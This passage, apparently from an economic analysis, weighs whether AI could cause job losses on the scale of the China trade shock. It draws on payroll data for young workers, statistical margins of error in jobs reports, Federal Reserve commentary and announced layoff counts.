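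*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily employers replace people with AI when AI becomes cheaper. The paper uses values of 0.5 for work that needs both AI and people and 5 for work that either can do. Under standard assumptions, cheaper AI raises an industry's demand for workers only if the price elasticity is larger than the elasticity of substitution. A price elasticity of 1 would be enough in the first case. In the second it would have to exceed 5, and only one of Bessen's six estimates, for cars in 1910, is that high.

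Even an occupation that gains jobs can become worse for the people already in it. Before smartphones, taxi drivers had to know the streets. Ride-hailing apps made that knowledge unnecessary, and many more people became drivers, Autor says in Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*. Experienced drivers faced more competition, and their knowledge lost its value. Growth can also be temporary. Banks hired more tellers for a while after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run, but teller employment is now falling as customers bank online.

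### Rivals that do not adopt

A firm that uses AI to cut its prices can take sales and jobs from its competitors, as Chinese factories did from American ones. The best evidence comes from an earlier technology, industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Employment grew about 11 percent more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms that did not. This difference alone does not show that robots create jobs overall, because the firms that bought them may have grown by taking sales from competitors.

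Firms that competed with robot users lost 2.5 percent of their employment when robot users' share of their market rose by 10 percentage points. Robot users accounted for about 20 percent of the industry. At that level, their growth added 0.7 percent to industry employment and losses at competitors subtracted 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent.

Firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy robots, which would exaggerate the benefit to the buyers. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. Still, it shows why employment at firms that use AI isn't enough to tell whether AI reduces employment overall. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports no large-scale fall in headcount among America's biggest listed companies. If AI follows the French pattern, the job losses will appear at smaller firms that compete with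 these companies.

Large companies seem better placed to benefit from AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on ChatGPT data, suggests that larger firms that have already invested in intangible assets may find it easier to choose good uses for AI and fit it into their work. AI could therefore widen existing gaps between firms at first.

A firm whose rival uses AI can buy the same software. Most furniture makers had no such option against Chinese competitors, because an American factory could match Chinese costs only by moving production or using machines to close the gap. But buying the software may protect the firm better than its staff. If customers don't buy much more at the lower price, workers lose jobs at the firms that adopt AI, at the firms that don't, or at both.

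*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this competition can push automation too far. Each firm that replaces workers keeps the savings and gains market share, but all firms share the loss of those workers' spending. Firms therefore automate more than is best for them collectively, and the excess grows as AI improves. The result depends on the assumption that total spending follows workers' incomes. The model also counts spending in dollars, so it understates how much consumers benefit from lower prices.

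### Installing software and building data centers

Autor sees speed as the most important similarity between the two shocks. He told Mounk that the labor-intensive factories would have faded over a couple of decades anyway, but that the labor market could not adjust when so many closed within a few years. Bessen's rule implies that faster progress creates jobs faster where demand is elastic. Speed does harm where demand is inelastic, or where the new jobs require skills that displaced workers have no time to learn.

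AI has spread quickly by the standards of earlier technologies. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI entered workplaces as fast as computers did after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In a December 2025 Census Bureau survey, 17 percent of American businesses reported using AI, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88 percent reported using it.

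Using AI somewhere in a business is different from reorganizing the business around it, and most of the firms in the McKinsey survey were still experimenting. Barr compares AI adoption with electrification, which raised productivity fully only after manufacturers had redesigned their factories over several decades. Manufacturers that adopt new technology often become less productive at first. A company can install an AI agent in a day, but it needs much longer to decide which work to give the agent and who is responsible for its mistakes.

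Computing capacity is another limit, and the one EIG emphasizes. In The New Bazaar, Adam Ozimek explains that the prices of AI and energy would rise if firms tried to replace 5, 10 or 15 million workers, so each further replacement would save less money. China had no comparable limit in its boom years, when migrants from the countryside gave its factories a vast supply of labor.

This argument is good evidence against mass replacement within a year or two, but weaker over ten years. Companies are building data centers quickly, and the limit also loosens if each task needs less computing. Neither limit rules out a shock as fast as China's. Rescaled to today's economy, its yearly losses would be 200,000 to 240,000 jobs, a small fraction of the millions that Ozimek has in mind.

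### Could interest-rate cuts offset the losses?

EIG expects interest-rate cuts to do more against a nationwide AI shock than they could for a few furniture towns. Lisa Cook (2026), another Federal Reserve governor, in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, doubts that rate cuts would work. She points out that AI could raise unemployment while the economy grows strongly, and then "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack is idle capacity that more spending would put to use, and without more of it, rate cuts might mainly raise prices.

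Suppose companies use AI to replace 100,000 financial analysts. If the analysts cut their spending and nobody else spends more, restaurants and builders lose customers and lay off staff too. Lower interest rates can restore that spending and those jobs. But suppose instead that shareholders and the remaining employees spend the gains from AI, so restaurants and builders stay busy, and the unfilled jobs are for nurses and electricians, which the analysts aren't qualified to do. Lower interest rates would lead employers to compete harder for the same nurses and electricians, and wages and prices would rise while the analysts stayed unemployed.

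EIG and Cook disagree less than they seem to. EIG claims only that monetary policy could offset the effect of job losses on demand, which is the first case. Ozimek accepts that demand for some workers could stay low afterward and proposes wage subsidies for them. Cook thinks education and workforce programs may suit the second case better. EIG and Cook still disagree about which case is more likely, and Barr warns that officials may find it hard to tell the two apart as they happen.

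Either way, the Federal Reserve may have little room to cut interest rates. Building data centers adds to demand before AI adds much to supply. Barr expects the boom to raise the *neutral rate*, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, because companies are borrowing to invest and households that expect higher incomes may save less. He thinks AI is therefore unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. Cook agrees that the neutral rate may have risen but says it could fall once the productivity gains arrive, or if more income goes to people who are already well off.

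Events in 2026 have supported this caution. Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* that in September Cook expected AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term and to lower inflation modestly within a few years. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that by mid-November inflation had accelerated and many officials on the rate-setting committee were signaling support for further interest rate increases. Chinese imports, by contrast, helped hold inflation down by making goods cheaper. If AI caused heavy job losses during the construction boom, the Federal Reserve would have to choose between fighting unemployment and fighting inflation.

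### Three scenarios and the limits of the benchmark

Barr describes three ways that AI could develop, and the China shock is a useful guide to only one of them.

**Gradual adoption.** AI spreads somewhat faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. Some occupations shrink and others grow, and the country avoids widespread joblessness. In February 2026 Barr thought the evidence fit this scenario best, but he did not rule out the others. The benchmark applies here because displaced workers, like the former factory workers, would be looking for jobs in an economy that was mostly still hiring. Barr expects many workers to retrain successfully, though he concedes that past efforts to help displaced workers are not encouraging. The China record is also a reason to expect less success.

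In a **"jobless boom,"** AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transportation. Layoffs soar, and over time a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable, even as the economy grows much richer. EIG writes that comparisons with the China shock would then be "pointless." When Chinese imports arrived, most American workers had no direct exposure to them, and displaced workers could look for jobs in unaffected industries. A jobless boom would leave few such industries, but it would also produce far more wealth to support people. The China record can't show which difference would matter more.

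Barr attaches no numbers to the scenarios, so it is hard to say how many layoffs would mark the shift from the first to the second. A better sign would be unemployment rising for several years while output grew unusually fast. Cook doubts that rate cuts would work under those conditions.

**Stalled progress.** AI stops improving much, perhaps because developers run short of data, electricity or capital, or because firms see too little benefit to keep investing. The main danger then moves from the labor market to the financial system. Barr compares this with the overbuilding of American railroads in the late nineteenth century and of fiber-optic networks in the early 2000s. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, similarly warned in November that disappointing returns could lower share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment. Those job losses would come from a fall in spending,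 so the Great Recession would be a better guide than the China shock, and interest-rate cuts would be a more suitable remedy.

Barr adds that the scenarios could vary by sector and unfold at different speeds. Medical transcription may already have gone through something like the second scenario, while most hospitals that once employed transcriptionists are still hiring nurses.

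## What employment data show so far, and what they could miss

The national unemployment rate showed little sign of trouble while Chinese imports were closing American factories. It averaged about 6 percent in 2003, after a mild recession, and 4.6 percent in 2006 and 2007, when a construction boom was adding jobs. The loss of factory jobs was obvious at the time, but economists took much longer to work out how much of it Chinese imports had caused and what had happened to the affected workers and towns.

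### How long it took to recognize the China shock

| Date | What happened or became known |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | China joins the WTO |
| 2006–2007 | Imports from China are still surging, and US unemployment averages 4.6 percent |
| About 2010 | The surge ends |
| 2013 | Autor, Dorn and Hanson publish the first measurements of the local damage, using data that end in 2007 |
| 2014 | Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues circulate their estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 million lost jobs, and a study of earnings records finds that low-paid workers lost the most |
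| 2021 | Autor, Dorn and Hanson find that exposed places still had lower employment rates in 2019 |
| 2025 | Autor, Dorn and colleagues use payroll records to show that newcomers took most of the new jobs in those places |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. Four years after China joined the WTO, unemployment was below 5 percent, and economists would not publish the first estimate of the local damage for another seven years. Economists can work faster now. In August 2026, Stanford researchers published results from payroll records that ran to June. The monthly jobs report gets far more attention, but it is poorly suited to detecting a shock of this size.

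### Why a loss of 17,000 jobs a month would be hard to see

In today's economy, a shock the size of the China shock would eliminate 200,000 to 240,000 jobs a year, or about 17,000 to 20,000 a month. The government estimates the monthly change in jobs by surveying about 119,000 businesses and agencies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the margin of error on that estimate is about 122,000 jobs either way, at a 90 percent level of confidence. If the Bureau reports a gain of 50,000, the 90 percent range runs from a loss of 72,000 to a gain of 172,000. A loss of 17,000 is about a seventh of the margin of error, too small to detect reliably in a single month's estimate.

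Job losses are easier to detect over several months combined, because the losses accumulate while the errors partly cancel. The margins of error below come from Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, which give a slightly smaller figure for a single month.

| Period | Jobs lost at 17,000 a month | Margin of error | Loss as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17,000 | ±116,000 | 15% |
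| 3 months | 51,000 | ±187,000 | 27% |
| 6 months | 102,000 | ±260,000 | 39% |
| 12 months | 204,000 | ±340,000 | 60% |

Even after a year, the loss would be well below the margin. If the margin kept growing with the square root of time, the loss would exceed it after about three years.

Once a year the Bureau corrects its survey against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every employee. The corrections can be much larger than a China-sized shock. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker 2026) lists downward revisions of 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024 and 898,000 for the year to March 2025, and a preliminary one of 79,000 for the year to March 2026. The largest averages about 75,000 jobs a month, more than four times the monthly loss from a China-sized shock. The records also arrive late. *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*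 (Berger 2026) reports that in late August 2026 they ran only to December 2025.

Even an exact count would not show how many jobs employers would have added without AI, which is harder to determine. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts average growth in 2026 at 71,000 jobs a month. If it would have been 88,000 without AI, nobody could tell from the total. The normal rate of job growth has also changed because fewer immigrants are arriving. Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

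The unemployment rate is no better a guide. If everyone who lost a job in a China-sized shock kept looking for work and found none, the rate would rise by about 0.12 percentage points in a year. The margin of error on a single month's change is about 0.3 points when unemployment is near 6 percent. The rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work, as many displaced factory workers did.

The unemployment rate can mislead. For example, in November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the rate fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026). An economist quoted in the article called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. But hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. We would not expect pay to lag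 behind prices if companies were competing hard for scarce workers.

Low unemployment is evidence against a much larger shock. The central Tufts forecast of 9.3 million lost jobs, spread over five years, comes to 155,000 a month. Over a year, that is more than five times the margin of error. For total employment to have grown by 71,000 a month despite those losses, the rest of the economy would have had to add 226,000 jobs a month while the labor force was shrinking. A net loss on that scale has not happened, but the Tufts figure is gross, so employers could still have displaced that many workers if other employers had rehired most of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026* shows how normal turnover could obscure such displacement, since 155,000 a month would be about 6 percent of the quarter's losses.

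#### Factories were easier to count than office work

Job losses are easier to detect when they are concentrated in one sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey* imply a margin of error of about 26,000 jobs a month for manufacturing, which is smaller than the average of 38,000 jobs that factories lost each month between 2000 and 2007. For professional and business services, which include many of the office jobs AI threatens, the margin is about 56,000.

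If a China-sized AI shock fell entirely on the information sector, which had about 3 million workers in 2022, it would eliminate nearly 7 percent of the sector's jobs each year, a loss that would be easy to notice. The same shock spread across the 22 million jobs in professional and business services would eliminate less than 1 percent a year. The monthly payroll survey sorts workers by industry, not occupation, so an accountant at a hospital counts as a health care worker. If hospitals, banks and retailers each employed fewer accountants, the payroll report would not show the decline in accounting jobs.

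### What payroll records show about young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) matched a sample of these records, covering millions of workers, to ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. In November 2025 they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that affected a whole firm, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

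In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 percent, but they had changed the measure. Their new headline figure leaves out the adjustment for firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest:

> 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

The gap on the same measure was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but now depend more on choices of method.

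The gap comes from a difference in hiring rates that opened after 2022. Since then, employers have hired less and workers have left their jobs less often at every age and level of exposure. Young workers' departure rate fell by a similar or larger amount where exposure was highest, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

The losses also vary with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly ask it for help. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks had employment growth about 10 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The difference was less than 2 points for every older group. Asking AI for help had no clear relationship with young workers' employment.

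Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment at the firms in their sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They call this a possible mild slowdown, which is roughly what a China-sized shock would look like. If those occupations held a fifth of the country's 159 million jobs, the two-point gap would mean about 640,000 fewer jobs in 43 months, or nearly 180,000 a year, just below the rescaled China rate. Occupations grow at different speeds for many reasons, so this does not show that AI caused the gap.

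### How much of the gap is due to AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a company that stops expanding may stop hiring beginners first. Many employers, especially in technology, had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could reduce the number of young programmers employed, even if AI had no effect.

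Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both. After they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was still about 18 points, partly because the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

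Over-hiring explains part of the decline, but mostly the part before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers rose about 13 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. That gain was gone by November 2022, and the most exposed occupations then lost about 17 more points relative to the least exposed. Dropping computer occupations and technology firms from the data made little difference.

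Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is closer.

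A more serious concern is that the gap may be smaller outside ADP's client firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind in the ADP sample but only 2 points behind in the government's American Community Survey, and that 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample has too many large firms, and the main analysis leaves out new businesses, where some young people may have found work. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also account for part of the discrepancy.

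#### Why the gap is not a count of lost jobs

Like the China estimates, the 19 percent is a relative effect. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026, on the same scale, the numbers were about 51 and 47. If the more exposed group had grown as fast as the other, it would have had 63 workers, so 12 jobs, or 19 percent, seem to be missing.

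But some of the four additional workers in less exposed jobs might otherwise have gone into programming or customer service. If all four would have, and neither group would have grown without AI, the exposed occupations lost six jobs and the age group as a whole lost two. The same records are therefore consistent with either 12 missing jobs or two, depending on what would have happened without AI.

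#### Evidence from other countries

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so if the decline began earlier, something else started it.

The pattern in France is similar to the American one. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Genre and Parpais analyzed a separate Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms and found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Firms expected a moderately negative effect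 on employment over the next three years.

Canadian data offer less support for blaming AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a general hiring slowdown, which hurts beginners most because they need new jobs, while older workers can keep the ones they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this explanation for the United States but think it is incomplete, because they found similar gaps in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds.

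### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 percent from the same period of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 percent, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the same release. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking that reason in 2023.

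At that pace, AI would account for about 155,000 announced cuts in 2026, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the rescaled China rate. The comparison is loose because announced cuts are gross and the China rate is net. The count of announced cuts is also unreliable and could be too high or too low.

The count of job cuts attributed to AI can be too high because companies announce cuts years ahead and choose which reason to give. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and a plan like that can enter the count all at once. The AI figure jumped from about 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November. A company may also want to tell investors about new technology rather than weak sales. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that companies sometimes use AI adoption as a cover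 for layoffs made for other reasons.

Challenger's count of AI job cuts can be too low because employers don't publicly announce most layoffs. American employers laid off or fired 21.2 million people in 2025, and Challenger's total was less than 4 percent of that number. A firm that cuts jobs after losing customers to a rival that uses AI will probably cite lost sales, not AI. The count also leaves out positions that employers decide not to fill.

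The types of companies that blame AI may be more informative than the total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the November cuts came from "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most on record for the industry.

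### Factories that close and jobs that never open

When a furniture plant closed in 2003, the closure could be traced. It had a date, the local newspaper covered it, and the workers filed for unemployment benefits and perhaps for trade assistance. Economists could also look up in customs records how many Chinese chairs and tables had entered the country that year.

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers, and 50 of them retire or quit each year. It used to hire 50 replacements a year, but with AI it hires 20. After five years it has 850 handlers and has laid nobody off. The 150 people it would otherwise have hired don't know they lost anything. Some work in shops and count as employed, while others have returned to college and don't count as part of the labor force. Those looking for a first job generally can't claim unemployment benefits because they have no work history.

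Much of the decline in factory employment also happened this way, but economists could measure it because they knew which towns and products to examine. There is no equivalent of customs records to show when a claims department starts using AI, so researchers have to infer it from exposure ratings, surveys or the data that AI companies release.

### What would reveal a China-sized AI shock early

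| Measurement | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hiring and departure rates by age and occupation, from payroll records | Departures rise in exposed occupations, or the hiring gap spreads to workers over 30 | The firms in the data may not be typical |
| Unemployment insurance records by age and industry | The gap for young workers appears across nearly all employers | The records arrive months late and don't identify occupations |
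| Employment rates of recent graduates and of people who last worked in exposed occupations | The rates fall while unemployment stays low | The government's monthly survey covers only about 60,000 households, so small groups are hard to measure |
| Employment at firms that adopt AI and at their competitors | Adopters grow, but the industry as a whole shrinks | Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster |
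| Pay and occupations of displaced office workers | Many are still in lower-paid work two or three years later | The answer comes only after the damage |

Payroll records are the most promising source because they are available quickly and are large enough to track 24-year-old programmers separately from 45-year-old ones. The Stanford team now updates its main results every month on a public dashboard. Unemployment insurance records could be used to check whether the pattern holds outside ADP's clients. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a Census Bureau researcher has found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government records.

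Employment data would show job losses sooner if the losses were concentrated in fewer occupations. If 200,000 to 240,000 jobs a year disappeared from the 12.8 million in the MIT memo's most vulnerable occupations, employment there would fall behind other occupations by nearly 2 percent a year, and payroll records could reveal that within a year or two. If the same losses were spread across the 43 million jobs in EIG's broadest exposed group, the gap would be about half a percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in growth between occupations.
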